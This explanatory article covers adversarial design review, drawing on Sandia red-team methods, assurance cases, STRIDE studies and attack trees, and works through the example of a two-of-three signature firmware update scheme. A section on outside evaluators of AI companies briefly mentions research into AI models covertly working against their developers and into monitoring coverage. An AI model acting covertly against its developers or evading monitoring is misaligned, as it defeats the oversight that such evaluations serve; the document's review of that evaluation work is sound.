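# Adversarial review of technical designs: finding weaknesses, judging objections and testing the answers

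## What adversarial review of a design is

Adversarial review is the examination of a design by reviewers whose job is to show how it could fail. Engineers use it for systems that someone may attack or whose breakdown would do great damage, such as encryption schemes, internet protocols, aircraft software and power grid controls. In an ordinary design review, reviewers check whether the design meets its requirements and whether the team can build it, while adversarial reviewers start out suspecting that there is some way to make it fail. Reviewers who take the viewpoint of an adversary or a determined critic are called a red team.

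### What goes in and what comes out

Reviewers need the design, usually as documents and diagrams, and the designers' claims about it. They also need a threat model, which states the failures and adversaries that the design must withstand, including the adversaries' knowledge, access and resources. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), which advises people who write internet standards, says a threat model should name the threats of concern and explicitly put others out of scope. Some threats have to be excluded because almost any system falls to an attacker with enough determination and money. In the paper's model of the internet, the attacker can read, delete, alter and forge nearly everything sent over the network but has not taken over the computers at either end. A reviewer may correctly show that a protocol fails once the attacker controls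 one of those computers, but that failure is outside the model.

An adversarial review produces a set of objections, an answer to each, and a decision about the design. An objection is a stated reason to think that the design, or the argument for it, fails. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* has a useful standard for writing one down, which is to name the attacker, the conditions the attack needs, what the attacker does, and what happens to the system and its users. Designers can check an objection written this way. A substantive objection would, if true, change the design, the claims made for it, or the decision to use it. Triage is sorting objections by substance, severity, and the effort needed to settle them.

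Investigation may then sustain an objection by confirming it, or refute it by showing it to be false. An answer is any response the designers give. They can offer a rebuttal, arguing that the objection is mistaken, or a mitigation, changing the design or its use to remove or reduce the weakness. They can also narrow the claim or accept the risk. Residual risk is the risk that remains after these responses and that the owner knowingly accepts.

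Sandia's *Information Design Assurance Red Team* describes a method that follows this sequence. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, developed it in the mid-1990s. Its assessors first describe the target system and its architecture, then identify what they call nightmare consequences. Next they look for strengths and weaknesses, and then for vulnerabilities that could lead to one of the nightmares. They finish with a ranked list of mitigations. Although the assessors take a hostile viewpoint, the system's own staff cooperate with them by handing over documents and joining the discussions, since the aim is to find as many attack paths as possible in the time available.

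### How it differs from a test or an audit

Several services with similar names compete for the same budgets. *Assessment Choices*, a short Sandia guide for system owners, compares the market to the Wild West and warns that providers use the same terms for different things. It sorts the services by what the owner needs to know.

| Service | When to choose it |
|---|---|
| Penetration test | The owner needs to know whether and how someone can breach the system's security |
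| Vulnerability assessment | The owner needs to find and fix the weaknesses of an off-the-shelf system, from a neutral viewpoint |
| Security audit | The owner needs to know whether systems and policies meet a standard |
| Red team assessment | The owner faces capable or adaptive adversaries and has a custom or critical system |

An audit compares a system with existing requirements, so a system can pass with a flaw that nobody thought of when writing the requirements. A penetration test can find such a flaw, but it usually needs a working system and covers only what is possible at one moment, as Sandia's *Red Teaming Quick Reference Sheet* (2017) points out. If the testers fail to break in, the owner learns only that this team did not break into this version. A design review examines whether the design explains their failure.

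A review of documents will miss a default password that an installer forgot to change, but a penetration test may well find it. Sandia therefore tells owners of complex systems that they may need a combination of methods.

Sources still use the terms inconsistently. Sandia's guide treats penetration tests as an alternative to red team assessments, while its 2017 sheet lists penetration testing as one of eight kinds of red teaming. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a *red team exercise* as a simulated attack under real-world conditions. A 2019 glossary from the University at Albany is much broader, covering any simulation of an adversary's decisions or behaviour whose results help to improve defences. Adversarial review of a design is closest to what Sandia's sheet calls design assurance red teaming, which needs no working system and is often most useful when only a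 prototype or an early document exists. A buyer who is told that "a red team looked at it" should ask what the team examined.

### Why reviewers look at designs before anyone builds them

The usual reason for reviewing a design early is that mistakes cost more to fix later. In *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (2004), Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues estimated how the cost of fixing a mistaken requirement grows in projects like a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. If the fix costs 1 unit while the team is still writing requirements, it costs 3 to 8 during design, 7 to 16 during manufacture, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is in operation.

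Engineers often repeat figures of this kind as a law, but the evidence for a law is poor. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, traced nearly every citation of the effect to one 1981 textbook and its related works. They examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, with more than 47,000 logged defects, and found no steep rise of the kind the older literature reports. Flaws introduced during design took a median of 11 minutes to resolve in design review and 13 minutes in system testing. Mistaken requirements took 13 minutes in requirements review and 33 in integration testing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

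How much this weakens the case for early review depends on the system. The median project in the sample lasted about two months and had a team of six, and the records stop before delivery, where Stecklein and colleagues put the largest costs. All the teams followed a process that stresses removing defects early, and they had removed 44% of them before coding began, so the data cannot show what happens to teams that skip that work. Menzies and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may still hold for high-assurance software and for the basic architecture of large systems. The cost argument for early review is probably weak for a web application that its owner can change every day. It is much stronger for hardware and for any decision that the maker cannot easily reverse after shipping.

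### The assurance case

Reviewers can attack a design's claims more precisely when the designers have written them out as an argument. One such argument is an assurance case, which uses structured reasoning and evidence to argue that a system has a stated safety or security property. A safety case is an assurance case for a safety property.

Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, gives a deliberately tiny example with three claims. The top claim is that a piece of software is correct, and two lower claims support it. The first is that the developers have tested the software adequately. The evidence for this is the test results, together with an account of how the developers chose the tests and how much the tests cover. The second is that the software in use is the software they tested, and the evidence for this is version records.

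Both lower claims are load-bearing, meaning that if either is false, the main conclusion is no longer supported. The version records matter because if they are wrong, the test results are evidence about some other program. A claim that the tests ran overnight would not be load-bearing, because the conclusion would still be supported if that claim were false.

In the assurance literature, a defeater is an objection recorded against a particular claim, piece of evidence or inference. Rushby takes the word from the theory of knowledge, where a defeater is something that would leave a belief unjustified if one came to accept it. He illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's stopped clock. Alice reads two o'clock from a clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, so her belief is true by luck. A design can also be secure by luck when the argument for its security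 is flawed. A reviewer who points out the flaw has a good objection to the argument, even though its conclusion is right.

Writers on assurance cases disagree about how firmly the lower claims must support the upper one. Most ask only that the lower claims strongly suggest it. Rushby wants them to entail it, because any gap leaves room for a defeater. Critics reply that real systems are too complex and uncertain for that. Rushby's answer is to move the uncertainty into the evidence. For example, an analyst who argues that a system is safe because the team has dealt with every hazard on a list should also claim explicitly that the list is complete, and support that claim with evidence of how the team compiled it. Nobody can be certain that the list is complete, but the stricter rule seems better for review because it requires the analyst to state the assumption, which a reviewer can then dispute.

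### An example: updates that need two of three signatures

Suppose a manufacturer sells network-connected controllers for water pumps and sends them new software over the internet. Anyone who controls the updates controls the pumps, because a firmware update is by definition remote code execution, as *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz) points out. The manufacturer proposes the following design.

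Three employees, the key-holders, each keep one private key, a secret number used to sign files. Every controller leaves the factory with the three matching public keys, which let it check signatures but not make them. The company's build server compiles an update and sends it to the key-holders. Each key-holder checks that the company has approved the release and then signs the file. The controller downloads the file with its signatures and installs the update if at least two of the three keys have produced a valid signature. Otherwise it discards the file.

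Real update systems use the same idea. The Update Framework's *Security*, documentation for a widely known design of this type, lists dependence on a single key as a known weakness of update systems and recommends requiring a threshold of signatures. If a device requires signatures from *t* of *n* keys, a thief needs *t* keys to sign an update alone, and the company can lose *n* − *t* keys and still issue updates. A two-of-three scheme therefore withstands the theft or loss of one key. Requiring all three signatures would withstand two thefts, but losing any key would prevent the company from issuing updates.

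The main claim is that no attacker within the threat model can make a controller install an update that the company has not approved. It rests on four supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | What it states | Evidence on file |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | A controller installs a file only if two different keys have validly signed it | Tests of the controller's checking code |
| Forgery | Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key | Published analysis of the signature method |
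| Custody | An attacker obtains at most one of the three private keys | Records of how the key-holders store their keys |
| Approval | A key-holder whose key is safe signs only updates that the company has approved | The written signing procedure |

The argument starts from the claim that any file a controller installs carries valid signatures from two different keys. The attacker holds at most one of those keys and cannot forge a signature for another. At least one signature therefore came from a key-holder whose key is safe, and that person signs only approved updates, so the company approved the file. This conclusion depends on all four supporting claims.

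The threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the design and complete control of the network between the company and the controllers, much as Rescorla and Korver assume for the internet. The attacker can read, change, store, forge and block anything sent over that network, and has the time and money to steal one private key, but cannot break the signature method. The model excludes physical access to a controller, as Moran and colleagues' does, and controllers that somebody has already taken over. The main claim covers what a controller installs, not whether an update arrives.

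Early review should be worthwhile for this sort of design. The public keys in each controller are its trust anchor, on which all its other trust depends. Moran and colleagues call replacing a trust anchor difficult and risky. Once the pumps are in the field, a fix to the update mechanism may have to be delivered through that same mechanism.

### The two errors

When a company reviews such a design, it can dismiss a valid objection and ship the weakness in every controller. It can also accept a mistaken one, and then spend months on an unnecessary repair or give up a sound design for a worse one.

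Rushby thinks an assurance case can be flawed in two ways, by overlooking a defeater or by resting a claim on evidence too weak to support it. He also concedes that requiring designers to deal with every possible defeater could invite reviewers to raise imaginary ones, which he calls "nuisance" defeaters, and could lead designers to pad the case against them. His remedy is to screen each proposed defeater for relevance and effectiveness, and to record why the designers rejected it so that they can dismiss the same objection quickly if it comes back. This should save a good deal of effort late in a project, when the record is full, but if the recorded reason was mistaken, the designers repeat their error with more confidence.

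A company can dismiss valid objections or act on mistaken ones, and guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A company that demands a working attack before it will consider an objection wastes little time on false alarms, but it will sometimes turn away a reviewer who was right. Acting on every plausible worry makes that less likely but wastes more time on false alarms. More careful investigation can reduce both errors, though it also takes time.

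The two errors also differ in how easy they are to notice afterwards. An attack may eventually show that the company was wrong to dismiss an objection, but if it abandons a sound design, that design is never used and so can't be shown to work. This makes it easy to overlook the harm that the second error can do by delaying a better design. Suppose the controllers now in the field accept any update that carries one signature. While the company spends months on a mistaken objection to the new design, a thief still needs only one key to get an update accepted.

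## Choosing the reviewers and setting the terms

Before reviewers search the pump manufacturer's update scheme for weaknesses, the company has to choose them and agree with them on what they may see, how long they have and who will read the report. Robbins, Clem and colleagues (2007), who belonged to Sandia's red team, cover this stage in *Red Teaming for Program Managers*, a set of course slides for people who buy reviews. In their experience, many of the biggest obstacles to a successful assessment concern why the owner needs it, who performs it, what the reviewers must deliver and how the owner will use the results.

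### What the owner has to decide

The company could ask its own engineers to attack the design. They know it best, but they share the assumptions they built into it. Robbins and colleagues explain the problem to managers with sayings such as "You Find What You Look For" and "You Can't Say Your Baby is Ugly". Engineers who designed a two-of-three scheme to withstand a stolen key will check that the controller counts signatures correctly. They may not ask what happens when one key-holder goes on holiday and leaves their key with another key-holder.

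*Testing a collaborative DDoS defense in a red team/blue team exercise* points out that researchers who test their own security systems have to play attacker and defender at once. It describes an exercise from October 2002 to May 2003 that separated the roles. Developers defended two systems built to stop floods of malicious traffic, a team that included Sandia researchers attacked the systems, and a third team ran the experiments and analysed the results. The exercise exposed significant vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show how much of this came from the attackers' independence and how much from the months of extra effort. The paper also calls such exercises very expensive and therefore rare, which is probably why many owners choose less extensive tests.

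An independent reviewer still needs to know the subject. Sandia adds specialists in fields such as cryptography to its core red team to suit each customer, according to an article from AFCEA, a US association for military communications. A cryptographer could examine the claim that nobody can forge a signature on a pump update, but might know little about how three busy employees look after their keys. Robbins and colleagues suggest asking a prospective team whether it has reviewed similar programs, how it imitates a particular adversary, and whether another team could reproduce its results.

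If a serious attacker could learn how a system was designed, withholding documents from reviewers mostly wastes their time. Sandia National Laboratories' team made this assumption about attackers, according to *Keep telling yourself*, a Sandia press release from around 2000. Owners sometimes want to withhold documents because a real attacker would not have them, but this can also leave part of the argument unexamined. If the pump company won't show anyone its key storage records, no reviewer can judge the claim that an attacker obtains at most one key.

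Reviewers may also have far less time than an attacker. According to the same release, a typical team has three to eight people, and an attack exercise lasts from a week to five months. A pump controller may stay in service for many years, and an attacker can work on it throughout. Full documentation makes up for some of this difference, because reviewers don't have to use their limited time working out what an attacker could learn at leisure.

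Reviewers may also gain from a particular result. One who hopes to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the client, and one paid per finding has a reason to pad the list. Robbins and colleagues tell buyers to ask whether a conflict of interest exists and how the review team knows. They also suggest asking whether the team can fix the problems it identifies. Having the same team do both may be convenient, but a team that sells repairs also benefits from finding problems.

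The right to publish matters most when the people at risk are not the people paying for the review. If the pump company withholds a damning report, the water utilities that run its controllers will never know about the flaws. Publishing at once could be worse, since it would give attackers the details before the company had a fix. Publishing after a set delay mostly solves both problems, provided the company cannot keep extending the delay.

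### Which adversary to imitate

Sandia tells its buyers to ask "Secure from whom?" before they settle anything else. Under its IDART method, the red team answers that question with adversary models, each a profile of one kind of attacker. *Red Team Methodology*, an archived page about IDART, separates the measurable parts of a profile (knowledge, access and resources) from intangibles such as motivation and risk tolerance. The team uses the models to rule out attacks that a given adversary would not or could not attempt, and to decide which protections should take priority.

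The best documented profile is the cyberterrorist. According to a 2010 summary of Schudel and Wood's *Modeling Behavior of the Cyber Terrorist*, this adversary falls between a sophisticated hacker and a foreign intelligence service. In the model, the attacker has hundreds of thousands to a few million dollars and all the design information about the target. The attacker has a specific goal, spends no more than the goal requires, and regards early detection as a serious failure.

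Because of that last assumption, the red team spent most of its time gathering intelligence, counted an attack as successful only if it also stayed hidden, and gave up before mounting attacks that carried too much risk. Team member David Duggan said in Sandia National Laboratories' release that such an adversary would look for the places people forget to defend, and would ignore the firewall if a modem were open. He added that a typical hacker may not mind being caught afterwards and may even want the notoriety. A team imitating the cautious attacker would therefore drop some attacks that a reckless one would try.

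For the pump updates, a disgruntled key-holder already has one valid key and knows the signing procedure, so they need only one more signature, which they might get by deceiving a colleague. They have little money and a good deal to lose. A criminal gang has money but no key, so it has to get two signatures, and it may not care if the company notices once the pumps have stopped. A review that models only the gang could easily miss the risk of a key-holder deceiving a colleague into signing.

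One red team may be unable to imitate every adversary. *Red Team Methodology* gives an example with three adversaries and two red teams. One team has the knowledge and skills to imitate adversaries A and B, and the other can imitate only B. An owner worried about B can hire either team, but an owner worried about C has to find another team or combine teams that can imitate C together. Even a team with the right skills may not use all of them in a particular assessment, and the owner won't notice without a written adversary model to compare with records of what the team did. A team that has already broken several similar controllers may also have knowledge that the adversary lacks, so its success could make that adversary look more dangerous than it is.

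In *Red Team Metrics v1.0* (2008), Sandia National Laboratories conceded that its original adversary models lacked adequate structure and definition. Those models divided adversaries into outsiders, such as nation-states and cyberterrorists, and insiders, such as application designers and network administrators. The division is crude, but it at least reminds a buyer who has thought only about outsiders that a network administrator can attack too.

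Over two years, Sandia's team broke into, or devised successful mock attacks on, all 35 systems it tested, using publicly available attacks that it announced in advance. This is good evidence against the belief that a well-guarded network must be safe. It is less useful for comparing designs, because the team succeeded against every system. The count also combines actual intrusions with attacks that the team only worked out, and the customers had volunteered. An owner would learn more from the team's records of where it attacked and how long each defence held than from the count.

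Sandia also applied its process to five projects of the Information Technology Office at DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Red Teaming of Advanced Information Assurance Concepts* (1999), Sandia's paper on the work, says red teaming is especially beneficial while a system is still in development and its designers can readily improve it. Sandia's red team was judging its own service, but its opinion agrees with the cost argument for reviewing hardware early.

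### Challenge in stages

An owner can use both insiders and outsiders, in sequence, as Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. Their starting point is motivated reasoning, the tendency to search for and interpret evidence in favour of a conclusion one wants. Developers writing a safety case for their own AI system want to show that it is safe, so they might, for instance, test its hacking ability on tasks that are unlikely to reveal that ability.

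Barrett and colleagues don't ask the developers to become impartial. They let them argue as strongly as they can and give them opponents who want to find flaws, much as a court sets a prosecutor against a defence lawyer. The procedure has a preliminary step and three rounds of challenge:

0. The organisation forms a team with varied backgrounds. For a case about misuse of AI in cyberattacks, it would include at least cybersecurity experts, safety engineers and specialists in frontier AI.
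1. The team holds regular sessions in which its members attack their own argument and record the weaknesses as defeaters.
2. The organisation appoints internal challengers, who know the subject but are not directly involved in building the case.
3. Third parties, such as evaluation organisations, government agencies or independent researchers, do the same from outside.

After each round of challenge, the developers revise the case and record any defeater they can't readily deal with as a residual doubt. Having colleagues review first saves money, because they can remove the obvious mistakes before expensive outsiders arrive. For the pump updates, the engineers would review first, then perhaps someone from the company's factory who knows how keys get into controllers, and finally an outside firm.

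Barrett and colleagues support the outside round with a report from someone who took part in an external review of a missile defence system. The review found a risk of inadvertent launch, and the participant thought it did so partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. Barrett and colleagues also cite a survey in which some experts warned that safety cases could become a box-checking exercise without thorough external evaluation. The anecdote and expert opinion make the proposal plausible, but neither measures how much each round adds.

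The comparison with a court is incomplete, because a court has a judge or jury to decide between the lawyers, and the four steps Barrett and colleagues describe include no such person. They expect the biases of the two sides to cancel, or at least to correct each other substantially, but the developers revise their own case after hearing the objections. An owner who adopts the procedure should probably name someone outside both groups to decide whether a revision answers the objection.

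Timing is another difficulty, because Robbins and colleagues want the red team involved as early as possible and present at design reviews, whereas the staged procedure brings in outsiders last. By then the pump company may have ordered its chips and settled how controllers store public keys, which would make a late objection very expensive to act on. The company could avoid some of that cost by having outsiders briefly review the decisions that are hardest to reverse early on, then carry out a full review later.

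### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

The opponents in the staged procedure argue against the design because that is their assigned role. Someone who does this regardless of what they believe is a devil's advocate, while a sincere dissenter thinks the design will fail.

Organisations have often tried to make it someone's job to disagree. Before the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli analysts agreed that Arab troop movements were no threat. After the war, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra, "the opposite side", to challenge prevailing assumptions. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) tell this story in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* and caution that the popular version, in which a "tenth man" must disagree whenever nine others agree, is partly fiction.

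Assigning someone to be devil's advocate gives the owner a critic even when everyone likes the design, and the critic doesn't risk a reputation for disloyalty. But colleagues know that the advocate may not believe the objections, so they can listen politely and carry on. The advocate can also stop once the duty seems done. The group may then be more confident in the design than before, because it thinks it has heard the other side.

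A sincere dissenter has more reason to persist than someone assigned to object, and usually has a particular failure in mind. An engineer who once watched a colleague sign forty files without reading them will press the point about key-holders when someone playing a part might not. But owners cannot make someone sincerely disagree, and a sincere dissenter may hold on to a mistaken objection long after others have refuted it.

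The difference between assigned and sincere critics often shrinks during the review. A red team starts with an assigned viewpoint, but once its members have found a way in, they believe the system is vulnerable and can show why. Assigning critics is therefore most useful for starting the search, while sincere belief matters more when an objection is hard to demonstrate and someone has to keep defending it. A design's owner can use both by asking known doubters to write down their objections before the review, and asking the assigned critics afterwards which of their own objections they believe.

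### What AI companies let reviewers see and publish

In 2026 several AI developers agreed to let outside reviewers work with their internal systems, on terms that varied considerably. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, took part in most of these arrangements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

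The terms were tighter in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what it published. METR disclosed these terms at the top of its post, so readers could at least take them into account.

Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It also set out its criteria for evaluators, including expertise in how evaluations can go wrong and independence, which rules out holding equity in the company they assess. The team has six members, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according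 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Even without a veto, the company under review can remove a great deal through redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

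A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the unredacted report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work. Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement, so its independence and competence matter more than they would if the evidence were public.

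OpenAI's arrangements date from November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, are unusually clear because it published them in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine selected models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

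| Review | Access | Company's control over the text | What the reviewers can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | One model, with its raw chain of thought | OpenAI must approve the post | What OpenAI approves |
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Extensive internal data | Anthropic can redact non-public information | Conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Selected models, evaluations and records | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information | Findings about released models only |

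The last restriction is serious because Transluce may find a problem in an internal model and be unable to tell the public. However, it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above the company's managers will see the evidence.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, has a longer engagement. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Agreed rules limit the team's access, and the team has the right to explain those limits publicly. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangements fall short of a September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce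 also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Money and personal ties raise further doubts. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI pays for computing and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

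The point about authority is hard to answer while the arrangements remain voluntary. The ties have not stopped METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold, though the company thought they had not. One published disagreement cannot show whether friendlier relations softened other judgements.

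Both companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic explained in October that companies pledged in the accord to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November agreements as keeping that pledge, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. But Stanciuc reported in September that no standards for such evaluations existed yet. Without them, a company can largely decide for itself what counts as complying.

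### Reviewing a model or a whole system

Even a reviewer with generous access can examine the wrong things. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as a way to question plans and assumptions, and that AI companies have reduced it to looking for flaws in individual models they have already built. Red teamers usually try to make a model produce something harmful, and they can miss failures that arise when the model interacts with users, other software and the organisation running it.

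They propose review at two levels. One team tests the model, while a broader review covers the whole system from inception through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. At inception, reviewers would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. During design, they would ask how components could interact badly and whether the planned oversight is practical. The broader review needs more kinds of expertise, since engineers may find a model's vulnerabilities while policy specialists notice a conflict with regulations.

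Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports part of this criticism with a practical example. Many risks depend on the company's procedures around a model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. An outsider who tests only the finished model shortly before release cannot see those procedures or anything that went wrong when the company used the model internally.

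Narrow reviews have advantages, however. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) illustrates them with a bank that hires people to test its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the testers lockpicks and rope. If it fears that someone will talk an employee into opening the vault, it gives them personnel files. Lockpicks could hinder the second test by making employees suspicious. CSET argues that the bank must choose which threat to test first if it wants thorough findings. The threat model then determines what the testers may try and how to judge the result.

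A team told to examine "the whole system" in six weeks will probably examine most of it superficially. A narrow review is more likely to settle its question, but it becomes misleading if the owner presents the answer as if it covered the rest of the system. The criticism by Majumdar and colleagues therefore applies less to any single narrow review than to an owner who commissions only model tests.

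Dividing the work by claims can keep each review narrow without leaving gaps. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluators try to verify or falsify. The pump company could do the same with its four supporting claims. A software team could examine the controller's checking code, and a cryptographer could examine the signature method. Neither would learn much about how the key-holders store their keys or what they do before signing, so the company would also need to send someone to watch them work.

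## Methods for finding weaknesses

A red team could read the documents on the pump updates and write down whatever looks wrong. Experienced reviewers find many flaws this way, but they tend to find the kinds they have seen before, and nobody can tell afterwards which parts of the design they considered. More systematic methods differ mainly in where the search starts.

| Method | Reviewers start from | They end with |
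|---|---|---|
| Threat enumeration with STRIDE | A diagram of how data moves through the system | A list of threats to each part |
| Attack tree | An attacker's goal | Routes to the goal, with their costs |
| STPA-Sec | Losses the owner cannot accept | Dangerous commands and their possible causes |
| Pre-mortem | The assumption that the design has already failed | Stories of how it failed |
| Builder-breaker exchange | A proposed design | A repaired design and the cases it has to handle |

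### Listing threats part by part

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, sorts threats into six categories whose initials form its name. Spoofing is impersonating a legitimate user or program, and tampering is changing data or software without permission. Repudiation means someone can deny having done something. The others are information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege, which means gaining rights one should not have.

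Analysts draw a data-flow diagram of the system, showing external entities (such as users), processes (running software), data stores, and the data flows that connect them. They also write down their security assumptions, for example that an attacker can read network traffic. Next they look up which of six kinds of threat apply to each part. A process is open to all six, an external entity only to spoofing and repudiation, and a data store or data flow only to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. For each combination of part and kind of threat, the analysts go through a checklist of specific threats, discard those their assumptions rule out, and document the rest.

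In the pump company's diagram the build server is a process, so the analysts have to consider tampering. An attacker who controls the server could add malicious code while it compiles an approved release. The key-holders would confirm that the company had approved the release and sign the file. The controllers would then install it, although nobody had stolen a key. The company's threat model doesn't mention the build server, so the designers have to decide whether to protect it or explicitly exclude it.

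The update's path to the controllers is a data flow. If an attacker changes the file on the way, the signatures no longer match. But the attacker can also keep an old update and resend it later. Its signatures are still valid, so a controller would go back to software with a flaw that the company has since fixed. This contradicts the main claim if "approved" means approved now, but not if it means approved at some point.

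Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, measured how well newcomers apply STRIDE. In the first two years of the study, 41 master's students in ten teams analysed a newspaper's digital publishing system, and two security experts marked their reports. The experts calculated precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, and recall, the share of existing threats that the team reported:

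precision = correct threats ÷ (correct + mistaken threats)

recall = correct threats ÷ (correct + overlooked threats)

The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 mistaken ones, and missed 39. Precision averaged 0.81 and recall 0.36. The students found 1.8 correct threats per person-hour, or 0.9 including the time they spent documenting them. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with login and permission controls. Their precision was 0.76 and their recall 0.31, and the rate fell to 0.5 threats an hour.

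Even the low recall figure may overstate how much the students found, because the experts counted a threat as overlooked only if it applied to the system and appeared in STRIDE's published catalogue. Teams that spent more hours did not reliably find more correct threats. The method doesn't seem to prevent thorough work, since one team found 53 of the 55 threats that applied to its part of the system, though it also reported 15 incorrect ones. The students seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

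Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, got much lower precision from 45 students, most of whom worked in pairs on a home monitoring system. Precision was 0.40 for pairs who examined the diagram one element at a time and 0.43 for pairs who examined each interaction between elements, a difference that was not statistically significant. The pairs found 2.5 and 3.57 correct threats an hour respectively, or roughly 1.3 and 1.8 per person, so they were no faster than the earlier students. Part of the low precision came from strict marking, which counted a threat as wrong if the pair left out its description. One pair submitted 70 threats, of which 63 were wrong. The 2018 experiment that Mbaka and Tuma replicated had larger teams and about twice the time, and reported precision of 0.62 and 0.58. Their replication did not measure recall.

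All these participants were students. A professional red team should do better, though the experiments cannot show by how much. But the typical failure of enumeration is probably the same for professionals. In the 2015 study, diagrams with an average of 14 parts produced an average of 214 possible threats each. Analysts who face a list that long are likely to group threats together, skip some, or give trivial ones as much attention as serious ones.

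One method is to consider what the owner stands to lose before listing threats. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared the two orders in an industrial case study, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019). Participants who assessed risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether attacks were feasible. Those who assessed it last found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The two groups were equally productive overall, so a team with little time should probably begin with the losses.

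### Working backwards from a loss

To build an attack tree, reviewers write an attacker's goal at the top and ask what would be enough to achieve it. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer, popularised the method in 1999. Reviewers join alternative routes with OR, and join steps with AND if the attacker needs all of them. They keep dividing steps until they can estimate what each one would cost the attacker, then work out the cost of the goal from the bottom up. The cost of an AND is the sum of its steps, and the cost of an OR is that of its cheapest branch.

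For the pump updates, the attacker's goal is to make a controller install an unapproved update. Suppose, using invented figures, that stealing a key costs $40,000 and tricking a key-holder into signing costs $25,000. Breaking into the build server costs $30,000, and hiding the malicious code from the engineers who test the release costs another $5,000.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Cheapest cost |
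|---|---|---|
| Obtain two signatures separately | Signature 1 AND signature 2, each by theft OR deception | $25,000 + $25,000 = $50,000 |
| Corrupt the build server | Break into the server AND hide the malicious code | $30,000 + $5,000 = $35,000 |
| Forge the signatures | Break the signature method | Excluded by the threat model |

The cheapest attack, through the build server, costs $35,000 and needs no stolen key. The company could require each key-holder to compile the approved source code independently and check that the result matches the server's file. An attacker using this route would then also have to break into two key-holders' computers. If each break-in costs $20,000, the total rises to $75,000. Deceiving two key-holders, at $50,000, would then become the cheapest attack, so the repair would raise the minimum cost of an attack by only $15,000.

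The repair does not make the attack more expensive for the disgruntled key-holder on the company's list of adversaries. This person's own signature is free, so the only cost is the $25,000 needed to deceive a colleague, both before and after the repair. Reviewers therefore need to recalculate the tree for each adversary.

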